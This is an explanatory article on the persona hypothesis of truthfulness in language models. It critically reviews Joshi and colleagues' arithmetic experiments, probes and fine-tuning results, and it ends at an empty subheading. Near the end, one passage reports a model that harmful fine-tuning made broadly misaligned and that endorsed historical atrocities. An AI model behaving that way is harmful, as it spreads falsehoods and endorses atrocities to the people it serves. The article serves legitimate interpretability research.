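# Nitish Joshi's arithmetic experiments on when language models form a truthful persona

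## The persona hypothesis and the arithmetic data built to test it

The persona hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how a language model, a program that learns to predict text, can tell true statements from false ones although nobody labels its training text as true or false. Roughly, it holds that a model sorts the sources of its training text into groups, one of which consists of sources that are usually right. Joshi, Rando and three colleagues proposed it in a 2023 preprint, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, and published a revised version under the same title in 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. To test the hypothesis, they trained small models on made-up arithmetic in which they could decide which sources were right about what. They report that a model separates true from false answers, and extends a source's truthfulness to a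 new operation, only when the truthful sources form a group.

The persona hypothesis tries to explain why a language model repeats some claims from its training text and not others. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, where a health agency and a conspiracy site may both have written about the same vaccine. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), whoever wrote it. How common each claim was in the text can't fully explain which one the model repeats, because the wording of a question changes the answer. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" gets a true answer, but "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" gets a false one.

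Models also carry information about truth in their activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". Without using any truth labels, they searched the activations for a direction that gives the two statements opposite truth values.

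With labelled examples, researchers usually train a linear probe. The probe takes the language model's activations h at some point in the text, learns weights w and a threshold, and predicts "true" when the weighted sum w·h exceeds the threshold. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limitations. An important one is that a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

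By 2026, researchers had found that probes for truth work well in some settings and poorly in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, for five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and carried over well to the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model changed its answer to please the user. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found truth directions reliable mainly for recalled facts, and much less so when judging a statement takes intermediate computation. These measurements describe trained models, whereas Joshi and colleagues wanted to know what in the training text puts information about truth into them.

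### Agents and personas

They started from Andreas (2022), who argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicts text better if it infers what kind of author is writing. An agent here is a source of text with its own beliefs, such as a person, a newspaper or a website. Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that the author believes.

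Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote what. A linear classifier that read the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced propositions of that type 89% of the time. The network could learn the difference between authors because each article is mostly consistent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

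This lets a model imitate sources such as the BBC or InfoWars, but gives it no basis yet for grouping the BBC's vaccine coverage with a physics textbook's account of gravity. Joshi and colleagues assume that no single agent is right about everything. If so, a general notion of truth requires a link between agents who are right about different things, and the persona is meant to provide it.

In the 2024 version, text comes about in two steps:

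- A persona generates agents: θ_agent ~ p_agent(· | λ_persona). Here λ stands for the persona's parameters, θ for one agent's beliefs and style, and "~" for a random draw.
- Each agent generates text: x ~ p_text(· | θ_agent).

Agents from one persona are alike because they come from the same distribution. A truthful persona is a group of agents who all tend to be right. Such a group lets a model extrapolate. If Wikipedia and the journal *Science* belong to the same truthful persona, a model can predict that Wikipedia will be right on a topic that only *Science* covers in the training data.

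The persona hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that a language model infers the persona behind a text from the context, represents that persona in its activations, and continues the text accordingly. The second is that this is possible only if the agents who write truthful text share features. The second claim is bolder because it makes shared features a necessary condition, and the arithmetic experiments are designed to test it.

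The definition of "persona" changes slightly between the two versions of the paper. In 2023 Joshi and colleagues defined it as a latent variable that emerges in the model during training, but in 2024 they made it part of the process that generates the data. It is safer to use the word only for the group in the data, which the researchers control, and to treat any matching representation inside the model as something the experiments still have to demonstrate.

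The hypothesis also leaves open which features define a truthful group. They might be formal prose and citations rather than accuracy. Joshi and colleagues even allow that labels from fact-checking websites could define the group, and they count this as a case of their hypothesis rather than a rival to it. That breadth makes the hypothesis hard to refute on real text. They define truth more narrowly. True text agrees with what most domain experts accept, and false text contains plausible errors that already circulate online, not errors the model invents.

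### The observations on Alpaca

Before the arithmetic experiments, Joshi and colleagues made two observations on a real language model, Alpaca. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023, *Alpaca*) had made it by fine-tuning (further training) Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong.

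The probe results use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of a classifier's "true" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches. The chance level of F1 depends on the mix of classes. A classifier that always says "true" scores 0.67 if half the cases are true, 0.33 if a fifth are, and 0.89 if four fifths are. For Alpaca, Joshi and colleagues used a weighted F1, which computes the score for each class and averages the two, weighted by class size.

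In the first experiment, Joshi and his colleagues used GPT-judge, an automatic grader, to label each of Alpaca's answers as truthful or not. They then trained probes to predict that label from the activations at the end of the prompt, before Alpaca began to answer. The best probe, at layer 17, reached about 65% F1, but performance varied widely by topic, reaching 80% for history and only 55% for stereotypes. In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were factually unrelated. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia and search questions did not raise it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

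If 39% of Alpaca's answers are truthful, a coin flip gets a weighted F1 of about 51% and always guessing "untruthful" gets about 46%, so the probe's 65% suggests it found something, though not a great deal. Guessing is also a lenient baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little without a floor (what simple features of the input already predict) and a ceiling (what the full input could predict). For a probe that reads only the question, the natural floor is a classifier trained on the question's text.

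Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran that comparison on six newer models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia questions. Their question-only probes reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, but the text classifier did slightly better on five of the six models. The probes did better on other sets of factual questions, where their performance mostly held steady while the text classifier's mostly dropped. Neither was much use on grade-school word problems. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" also scored low on the probes, so the probes may be detecting something closer to confidence than to a persona.

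The fine-tuning result is harder to dismiss, but it too is weaker outside TruthfulQA. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, with margins of error of more than ten points either way. Training on false answers still cut the share to 31%. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, a pattern a model could learn.

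All of this work dates from 2023 and uses a model that is small and weak by 2026 standards. The bigger problem is that the claim about the data concerns what would happen if the training text had a different structure, and nobody varied Alpaca's training text. Alpaca's truthfulness might come from LLaMA's web data or from the 52,000 answers that another company's model wrote, and the two experiments can't separate these sources. In ordinary text, truth is also mixed up with style, topic and frequency, which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives as a reason for using synthetic data. Joshi and colleagues therefore made their own data.

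### The arithmetic data

Every item in the data is one equation of the form "a | x op y = z". The letter a is a token that names the agent, x and y are whole numbers, op is an operator, z is the answer, and the bar is only a separator. Each operator has two possible rules. The experimenters pick one at random to be the true interpretation, written op^T, and the other becomes the false interpretation, op^F. To generate an equation, they

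1. draw an agent, an operator and two numbers between 1 and n, each uniformly at random;
2. look up p(a,op), the probability that this agent uses the true rule for this operator;
3. set z to op^T(x, y) with that probability, and to op^F(x, y) otherwise.

The experimenters draw a probability p(a,op) for each agent and operator, between 0.8 and 1 if the agent is truthful and between 0 and 0.2 if it is untruthful. They never use 0 or 1, reasoning that real sources are not perfectly reliable or perfectly wrong. In the two-step process, the range corresponds to the persona, an agent's list of probabilities to θ, and the equation to the text.

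Suppose an operator has op^T = x + y + 12 and op^F = x + y + 40, and let x = 23 and y = 31. The true answer is 66 and the false one is 94. Agent A is truthful, with p = 0.9, so it writes "A | 23 op 31 = 66" nine times in ten and answers 94 otherwise. Agent C is untruthful, with p = 0.1, so it writes "C | 23 op 31 = 94" nine times in ten and answers 66 otherwise. Across both agents, 66 and 94 are equally common, so a model that used only overall frequency would give each a probability of one half. A model that takes the agent into account can predict the answers much more accurately.

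Personas start to matter when an agent has no record on an operator. Suppose half the agents are truthful on every operator and half on none. If agent A uses the true rule for one operator about nine times in ten, an observer can tell which half A belongs to, because the two halves' ranges don't overlap. The observer should then expect A to use the true rule on any other operator with a probability of about 0.9. Now suppose instead that a separate coin flip had decided, for each agent and each operator, whether the agent is truthful there. A's record on one operator would carry no information about the others, and the best estimate would be 0.5. The comparison data in the experiments resemble this second case, except that the experimenters assign each agent its own mix of true and false operators by design. An ideal reasoner could extrapolate only in the first case. Whether a trained network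 does the same has to be tested by experiment.

"True" is an arbitrary label in this data. Adding 12 is not inherently more correct than adding 40, and the model never sees the labels. It can, however, learn which agents agree with each other from one operator to the next, and a group of reliably wrong agents is as coherent as a group of reliably right ones.

The two main tests use different rules. In the probing test, both rules add a constant to x + y, with constants drawn at random between 0 and 70 and n = 100. The test on new operators uses hand-written rules about digits and n = 200. One of its true rules adds the first digit of x + 4 to the first digit of y + y. Joshi and colleagues chose these rules to be unrelated to one another but similar in complexity, so that a model would learn them at about the same stage of training.

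### The model and its training

The model is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 4 layers, 4 attention heads per layer, and a width of 128. If its feed-forward blocks are the usual size, it has roughly 0.8 million parameters, compared with Alpaca's 7 billion. Joshi and colleagues trained it from scratch to predict each next token, for 20,000 steps of 512 examples, using the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of 0.001. They trained on a random 70% of the equations and kept 30% for testing. The full set for the probing test has 320,000 to 800,000 equations, depending on the number of operators, so each training equation appears about 18 to 46 times during training.

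Each digit, agent and operator is a single token, so "A | 23 op 31 = 66" is ten tokens long, plus a marker at each end. The sequence begins with the agent's name, whereas a model of real text has to infer the source from the writing. Most of the sequence is unpredictable because the agent, operator and numbers are chosen at random. Only the digits after the equals sign can be determined from the earlier tokens, which contain all the information needed to produce either answer.

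## Can a probe tell whether the answer will be true?

Joshi and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the equals sign, just before the model answers, to predict whether the answer would be true. They had run a similar experiment on Alpaca, but here they could also change the language model's training data. They expected the probe to work only if that data contained a truthful persona.

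### The two data sets and the result

Both data sets have four agents, A to D, and 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. In the persona data, A and B are truthful on every operator, and C and D on none. In the comparison data, each agent is truthful on its own separate quarter of the operators, a figure that Joshi and colleagues give only in the 2023 version. With eight operators, the assignment might look like this:

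| Agent | Truthful on (persona data) | Truthful on (comparison data) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 to 8 | 3 and 4 |
| C | none | 5 and 6 |
| D | none | 7 and 8 |

After training a language model on one of the data sets, Joshi and colleagues trained the probe on 5,000 examples from half of the operators and tested it on 5,000 from the other half. They split the operators because a probe that had seen all of them could have memorized which combinations of agent and operator give true answers. They repeated the procedure with three random splits and reported the F1 score of the best layer.

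The probe had a higher F1 with the persona data than with the comparison data at all four operator counts, and its scores varied less from split to split. Joshi and colleagues suggest that without a persona the probe has nothing general to learn, so its behaviour on new operators is arbitrary. They conclude that true and false statements can be told apart only if the agents form a persona.

In the 2023 version, Joshi and colleagues picked the best layer by its score on the test examples, which inflates the scores. This inflates noisy scores the most, and the comparison scores were noisier, so it probably narrowed the gap rather than creating it. With eight operators, the 5,000 test examples come from only 16 combinations of agent and operator, so they provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. The three repeats changed how the operators were split but didn't retrain the language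 model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between trained models.

### Why the probe fails without a persona

In the table's comparison data, only A and B are truthful on operators 1 to 4, each on two of the four. If a probe trained on these operators relies on who the agent is, a sensible rule is to predict "true" for A and B and "false" for C and D. On the training operators, this rule catches every true answer and half of its "true" predictions are correct, so its F1 is 0.67. On operators 5 to 8, all the true answers come from C and D, so the same rule has an F1 of 0.

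Now suppose the probe trains on operators 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each agent is truthful on exactly one of these and exactly one of the four test operators. Knowing the agent therefore doesn't help predict whether an answer will be true in either set, and the probe can do little better than predict "false" every time.

There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight operators for training. Six of them are as misleading as the first example, and 16 are as uninformative as the second. In the other 48, one agent has both of its truthful operators in the training half and another has both in the test half. Knowing the agent's identity doesn't help in any of the 70, because each agent is truthful on only two operators, and the more of them are in the training half, the fewer are left for the test half.

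This probably accounts for much of the variance, since the score depends heavily on which split comes up. It also means that a probe that relies on the agent's identity gets either no information or the wrong information, so "arbitrary" is too mild a word. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the language model has failed to learn which agents are right about which operators. To predict the equations well, in the comparison data as much as in the persona data, the model has to learn which constant each agent usually adds for each operator.

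### Different chance levels

The two data sets also differ in how many answers are true. If the model follows the rule that each agent usually follows, about half of its answers are true after training on the persona data, but only about a quarter after training on the comparison data. (In the training equations themselves the shares are about 50% and 30%, because agents depart from their usual rule about one time in ten.)

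F1 is sensitive to this. Joshi and colleagues specify a weighted F1 for Alpaca but call the arithmetic score simply F1, so it could be either the weighted score or the ordinary F1 for the class "true". The chance levels are quite different:

| Guess | Ordinary F1, persona | Ordinary F1, comparison | Weighted F1, persona | Weighted F1, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
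| Always "false" | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

If the score is ordinary F1, always guessing "true" without using the activations scores 0.27 higher on the persona data than on the comparison data. If it is weighted F1, always guessing the more common class scores 0.31 higher on the comparison data, and the persona probe's lead is more impressive than it looks. The Alpaca charts include a line for random guessing, but the arithmetic chart doesn't. Its scale is marked from 0.3 to 0.8, so a difference of 0.27 would take up more than half of it.

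The unequal shares are a problem for the design as well as the score. In the comparison data, three out of four agents use the false rule for any given operator, so the true answer is always the rarer one. A probe could in principle succeed there without any persona, if the activations encoded whether an agent was following the rarer rule.

The experimenters could have made a closer comparison with 12 operators. For each of the six possible pairs of agents, they could have made that pair truthful and the other two agents untruthful on two operators. Half of all answers would be true, as in the persona data, but any two agents would agree on only a third of the operators. A gap between these two data sets would be much easier to attribute to grouping.

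### Reading the agent's name

Joshi and colleagues split the operators so that the probe would have to rely on features that generalize, by which they mean personas. But the same four agents appear in both halves of the split, and every equation begins with the agent's name. In the persona data, A and B usually give true answers and C and D usually give false ones, so a lookup table with four entries would be right almost every time without access to the language model. Garg recommends computing this kind of baseline from the input, and here it is close to the maximum possible score.

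A probe could score well even if the model had no persona. Suppose the model represents the four names as four unrelated directions in its activations, with A no closer to B than to C. A linear probe can divide four such points in any way, so it can still put A and B on one side. Probes trained on these same four directions would score well on the persona data and poorly on the comparison data, because the names predict the labels only in the persona data. The gap that Joshi and colleagues found could therefore appear even if the two language models represented agents in the same way.

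Garg describes a similar problem with probes that Chen and colleagues published in 2024. The probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. But a classifier that used only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%, because the role-played users had revealed their attributes in what they wrote. Garg concludes that such scores can't show whether the model represents the attribute.

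Testing a probe on different material can get around this problem, but only if the new material lacks the cue that gave the answer away. Marks and Tegmark's 2023 truth probes, trained on statements comparing numbers, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. Garg's text classifier was at chance there, because no useful cue in the wording carried over from numbers to translations. In the arithmetic test, however, the agent's name carries over from one half of the operators to the other.

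A better test of grouping would also split the agents, training the probe on A and C and testing it on B and D. The probe would succeed reliably only if the model represented B like A and D like C, which is what having a persona in the activations would mean. The test would need more than four agents, since a probe could easily get two right by luck. A shared representation for each group would be useful on the persona data because the model could predict which constant an agent will usually add from the agent's group and the operator, without storing a separate list for each agent. But the original probe can't show whether training produces this representation.

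Another useful comparison would be with a probe trained on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper includes a similar result for BERT, an older language model, in which a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews even after the model's weights had been replaced with random ones. It recommends repeating the analysis on randomized copies of the network, and 20 copies are enough for a test at the 5% level. Joshi and colleagues report no such comparison. A probe on a randomized copy might do quite well on their persona data, because even untrained attention layers can carry some information about the agent's name to the equals sign.

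Oddly, the probe on the trained model seems to have scored lower than the name alone would allow, since the chart's scale is marked only up to 0.8. If the score is ordinary F1, the persona probe can't have beaten a constant guess of "true" by much more than 0.2. The score may be low because the model often doesn't have to choose a rule at the equals sign. With constants of 12 and 40, for example, 50 and 60 give either 122 or 150, which both start with 1, so the choice of rule matters only at the next digit. With these constants, the true and false answers share their first digit for about 55% of all pairs of numbers. Probing at the first digit where the answers differ might give a clearer result.

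### "Much better" and "only if"

The chart's published caption is more cautious than the conclusion in the text. In that caption, a probe does "much better" when there is a truthful persona, and in the 2023 caption the task is only "harder" without one. Both wordings fairly describe the two data sets. The "only if" in the text is a claim about every possible data set without a persona, but Joshi and colleagues tried just one arrangement, in which knowing the agent could never help the probe on new operators. Other regularities might separate true answers from false ones even without a group of truthful agents. For example, false answers might be more varied than true ones, a possibility that later experiments examine.

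### Swapping true and false

Even a perfect probe would not have found truth as such in this data, because the two rules for each operator differ only in a constant drawn from the same range. If the experimenters had swapped the labels "true" and "false" throughout the persona data, A and B would be the untruthful agents and C and D the truthful ones. The result would still be persona data of the same kind, with every equation unchanged.

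The language model therefore has no way to learn which group is truthful. The probe gets this from the labels in its training examples. If the labels were swapped, it would learn just as easily to classify C and D as truthful. A method that uses no labels, like the one Burns, Ye and colleagues developed, could at most recover the division into two groups. This is consistent with the persona hypothesis, which is about groups. But the probe can detect only group membership here, and in real text something else would have to connect that group to the facts.

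The comparison data don't have this symmetry. Swapping the labels there would make each agent truthful on three quarters of the operators instead of one quarter. Joshi and colleagues describe these agents' lists of probabilities as nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have little in common. With eight operators and typical probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the cosine similarity between two agents' lists is about 0.24, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means parallel. Swapping the labels would raise it to about 0.74 without changing the equations. By this measure, A and C in the persona data are almost perfectly parallel, even though they disagree about every operator. How often two agents use the same rule is a better guide to whether they form a group, because it doesn't depend on which rule the experimenters call true.

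Joshi and colleagues concede in their discussion that their experiments show only that there are features a model can use to group truthful agents. Because they don't know what those features are or whether they are spurious, they think it would be hard to conclude that language models have robustly learned what truthfulness is.

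## Does an agent's truthfulness carry over to a new operator?

A probe learns from labels that the language model never receives, so the probing test gives little evidence of how the model itself treats the agents. In their second test, Joshi and colleagues tested the model's own answers. They left some agents' equations for one operator out of the training data, then checked which of the operator's two rules the model followed for those agents. The operator is new only for these agents, since the training data includes many equations with it from others.

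### Seven agents and four operators

Both data sets have seven agents, A to G, and four operators. A, B and C write equations with all four operators, while D, E, F and G use only the first three. In the tables, T means an agent is truthful on an operator, U means it is untruthful, and a question mark means the combination never occurs in training.

Persona data:

| Operator | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
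|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | U | U | U | U | T |
| 2 | T | T | U | U | U | T | T |
| 3 | T | T | U | U | T | T | T |
| 4 | T | T | U | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Comparison data:

| Operator | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | U | U | U | U | U | T |
| 2 | T | U | T | U | U | T | T |
| 3 | U | T | U | U | T | T | T |
| 4 | U | T | T | ? | ? | ? | ? |

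The two data sets differ only in how agents A, B and C behave. In the persona data, A and B are truthful throughout and C is untruthful throughout. In the comparison data, each of the three is truthful on two operators. Agents D, E, F and G behave the same way in both data sets, each a little more truthful than the one before.

In the last pair of rules in the paper's list, the true answer is the first two digits of x + x, and the false answer is the sum of the last digit of x + y and the first two digits of y. If these are the rules for operator 4 and the model is given "G | 57 op 68 =", the true answer is 11 and the false one is 73. The model has been trained on both rules, because A, B and C between them use both, but it has seen no examples of which one G uses.

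The frequency of the true answer can't explain a difference between the two data sets. In both, two of the three agents who write equations with operator 4 are truthful on it, so a model that relied only on frequency would always give D, E, F and G the same prediction, a probability of about 0.63 for the true answer. The comparison is therefore fairer than the one in the probing test, where the share of true answers differed.

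Joshi and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with randomly chosen operator definitions. For each of the four agents, they averaged the probability the model gave to the true answer across the held-out equations. They did the same for the false answer, which is useful because the model could give most of its probability to neither.

With the persona data, as the agents' truthfulness increased from D to G, the probability of the true answer rose and the probability of the false answer fell. The model followed the true rule for G and the false rule for D, and results for these two agents varied much less between runs than results for E and F. With the comparison data, there was no consistent trend, and the model followed the false rule for G even though G had been truthful on every operator it had used.

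### Counting disagreements

Joshi and colleagues explain the surprising result for G by its resemblance to A. In the comparison data, A is the agent closest to G, since both are truthful on operators 1 and 2. A is untruthful on operator 4, and the model extends this to G.

The paper applies the idea only to G, but it extends easily to the other agents by counting how many times each one disagrees with A, B and C on operators 1 to 3 and copying the closest agent's behaviour on operator 4. The counts and predictions below are not in the paper.

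| Agent | Disagreements with A, B, C (persona data) | Prediction | Disagreements with A, B, C (comparison data) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3, 3, 0 | U | 2, 1, 1 | T |
| E | 2, 2, 1 | U | 3, 0, 2 | T |
| F | 1, 1, 2 | T | 2, 1, 1 | T |
| G | 0, 0, 3 | T | 1, 2, 2 | U |

In the comparison data, D and F are each as close to B as to C, but the tie doesn't matter because B and C are both truthful on operator 4.

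For the persona data, the predictions match the reported results for D and G. For the comparison data, they nearly reverse what the agents' own records would suggest, with the model expected to treat the least truthful agent as truthful and the most truthful as untruthful. The paper's text confirms this only for G. It describes the rest as having "no consistent trend", which fits a pattern that doesn't rise from D to G but also fits many others.

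A less crude rule than copying one agent is a weighted vote among A, B and C, with less weight for those who disagree more. If, for illustration, each disagreement cuts an agent's weight to a quarter, the predicted probabilities that D, E, F and G use the true rule are about 0.03, 0.33, 0.89 and 0.99 in the persona data, and 0.89, 0.99, 0.89 and 0.33 in the comparison data. In the persona data, the probability rises steadily with truthfulness and is closest to 0 or 1 for D and G, much like the reported result.

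The predictions for E in the persona data and G in the comparison data are the least certain. In both cases, one agent at a distance of one disagreement votes for the false rule, and two agents at a distance of two vote for the true rule. If each disagreement cut an agent's weight by less than half, the two more distant agents would outweigh the closer one, so a small difference between training runs might change the answer.

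### Does "persona" add anything to similarity?

The voting rule compares the agents' records, much as a shop might recommend a film to a customer because customers with similar tastes liked it. It uses no notion of truth and no groups. Since the rule accounts for the results in the text, the experiment gives little reason to think that the model represents a persona rather than just similarities between particular agents.

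The results for D fit poorly with the idea that a group is necessary. In the persona data, C is the only untruthful agent with any equations for operator 4, so the model's consistent answers for D seem to depend on C alone. If one agent is enough for D, one should be enough for G, and removing B from the persona data should make little difference. Joshi and colleagues did not try removing B.

They could reply that C and D form a group. The 2023 version gives this some support, since Joshi and colleagues count G together with A and B as a cluster of mostly truthful agents. But by the same standard, B and E form a group in the comparison data. They behave identically on operators 1 to 3, and a model that learned this could extend B's behaviour on operator 4 to E.

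The comparison data are also more orderly than they look. The labels "true" and "false" are arbitrary, as they were in the probing test, and here the experimenters could swap them for some operators and not others. If they swapped them for operators 3 and 4, A would be truthful on all four operators, B would be untruthful on all four, and C would still be mixed. The equations would not change, so for the model the comparison data are equivalent to data with one wholly truthful agent and one wholly untruthful agent, but they lack a second agent that always agrees with A.

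The model extrapolates in both data sets, but its extrapolations match the experimenters' labels only in the persona data. A model that extends behaviour from one agent to a similar one will extend truthfulness only if sources that are right about the same familiar topics also tend to be right about a new one. This finding supports the idea that the structure of training data matters, but it doesn't establish that the model needs a truthful persona in any stronger sense.

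Personas and similarity are compatible explanations, because a persona is a fact about how the data arose and a model can use similarity to exploit it. Their predictions would differ if no agent with a record on the new operator shared any operator with the agent in question. Suppose H writes only about operator 1, J only about operators 1 and 2, and K only about operators 2 and 3, and all three are truthful. H and K share no operator, so a model can't compare them directly. It could still predict H's behaviour on operator 3 if it placed all three in one group, with J as the link. This case is closer to the Wikipedia and *Science* example that motivated the hypothesis, but in the actual data A, B and C have used every operator, so direct comparison is always possible.

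The persona data also fit poorly with the assumption that no source is right about everything, since A and B are truthful on every operator. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that real truthful sources don't agree on every fact. A closer test would have each member of the truthful group get different operators wrong.

### How the account changed between versions

The 2023 version describes the comparison data differently. Joshi and colleagues had run the experiment only four times and reported very high variance, with the probability of the true answer near 0 in some runs and near 1 in others. They attributed this to the agents sharing no features by which the model could group them. The 2024 version, which has ten runs, adds the finding that the model is untruthful for G and the explanation based on the closest agent.

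Six more runs are a clear improvement. If each run were a coin flip between 0 and 1, the average of four runs would have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the average of ten would still have one of 0.16. But the two explanations predict quite different behavior. The model's choices should be erratic if nothing in the data guides it, and fairly predictable if it follows the closest agent.

Both explanations could be partly right. For G, the closest agent and the majority of agents favour different rules, so a model might use either rule, though it would usually follow A. For D, E and F in the comparison data, the closest agents and the majority both favour the true rule, so a similarity account would struggle to explain large differences between runs there. An average alone can't show how much the runs differ, since 0.5 could come from ten uncertain models or from five that always use one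 rule and five that always use the other. The standard deviation would be close to 0 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second. Results for each agent in each run would be more informative still.

### Does the model compute both answers?

A further experiment looks inside the model to test whether it first works out which persona an agent belongs to and then computes only the answer that persona would give, or computes both answers and then chooses. Joshi and colleagues included this test in the main text in 2023, calling it preliminary, and moved it to an appendix in the published version.

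Joshi and colleagues took a model trained on the persona data and fitted two linear probes to its last-layer activations, one to predict the true answer and one to predict the false answer. To keep the task small, each probe predicted only the first digit at which the two answers differ. If the true answer is 23 and the false answer is 26, the probes read the activations at the "2" and should predict 3 and 6. Control probes predicted the answer that a different operator's rule would give. The researchers trained all the probes on 50,000 examples and tested them on held-out equations for operator 4.

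| Accuracy of the probe for | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 93% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Control for true answer | 48% | 45% | 45% | 46% |
| False answer | 96% | 95% | 91% | 79% |
| Control for false answer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24% |

Both answers can easily be read from the model, whichever agent is writing. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes and stores both, then "picks" one according to the persona. They add that this could help explain why fine-tuning makes models more truthful, as it did with Alpaca, because fine-tuning would only have to change which answer the model picks, not teach it new answers.

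The first half of this inference is plausible, but the design of the data almost guarantees it. Every agent departs from its usual rule about one time in ten, so to predict the next digit well, the model has to compute both answers and give each some probability. Agents who never departed from their rules would make a harder test, since the model could then predict well by computing just one answer. The accuracies are also higher for the answer each agent usually gives, especially for G, as one would expect if the probes partly reflect the probabilities the model is about to output.

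The controls are not very well matched either. Under the rules listed last in the paper, the true answer depends on x alone and begins with 1, 2 or 3 for 166 of the 200 possible values of x. A probe could reach some of its accuracy from the digits of x, without using the model's arithmetic. The two controls differ by about 20 points, which suggests that the digits are much easier to guess under some rules than others. A probe on an untrained copy of the network would be a fairer baseline because it would have to predict exactly the same digits.

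Even a perfect probe would not establish the second half of the inference. "Compute both, then pick" describes an order of events, but last-layer activations come after any picking. An answer can also be present in the activations without the model using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain final-layer activations, but replacing those activations did not change the model's prediction. In middle layers, replacing activations changed the prediction even though probes could recover little about the count.

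Small transformers trained from scratch can show the same gap. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, but on the harder versions of the task, removing the directions the probe relied on from the activations didn't reduce accuracy. When they stopped the model from attending to the bracket it had to close, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only about one point. Other interventions suggested that the removed directions do play some part in steering attention. Probes for truth have the same limitation. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the internal features that best matched a true/false probe were not necessarily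 the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

In the arithmetic model, an intervention on the agent's name could directly test whether the model works out both the true and false answers before picking one. The name comes before the numbers, so the activations at its position contain nothing about them. Experimenters could run an equation by D and, from a given layer onwards, replace the activations at the name with those from an equation by G. Suppose they started the replacement at a late layer, where probes could already read both answers at the equals sign. If the model's answer still switched from false to true, that would greatly strengthen the case that it computes both answers first and chooses between them late.

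Results from larger models resemble the "pick" reading. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In middle layers, the probes still mostly gave the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. This test is stricter than the arithmetic one in one respect, because the probes never saw an untruthful context in training, but it still shows only that the correct answer is available in the model's activations.

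Whether fine-tuning changes only which answer a model gives seems to depend on the kind of fine-tuning. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures and used truth probes to score false claims that the figures would have believed. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model adopted the character almost every time. This is roughly what one would expect if the training changed the model's answers but not its representation of truth. But in a model that harmful fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, the scores of denials and endorsements of historical atrocities rose by 0.28. A change that large is hard to explain as only a different choice of answer,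 though it too was measured with probes.

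## What later experiments say about training data and truth

Joshi and colleagues list three ways their arithmetic data are simpler than real text. A token names the agent at the start of every equation, true and false answers are equally hard to compute, and truthful agents agree on most, if not all, operators. Later researchers have trained models on data without a named source, and on data where the false answers are harder to predict than the true ones. Much less is known about whether truthful sources agree in real text, because the only available estimate measures something else.

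### Truth without a named source

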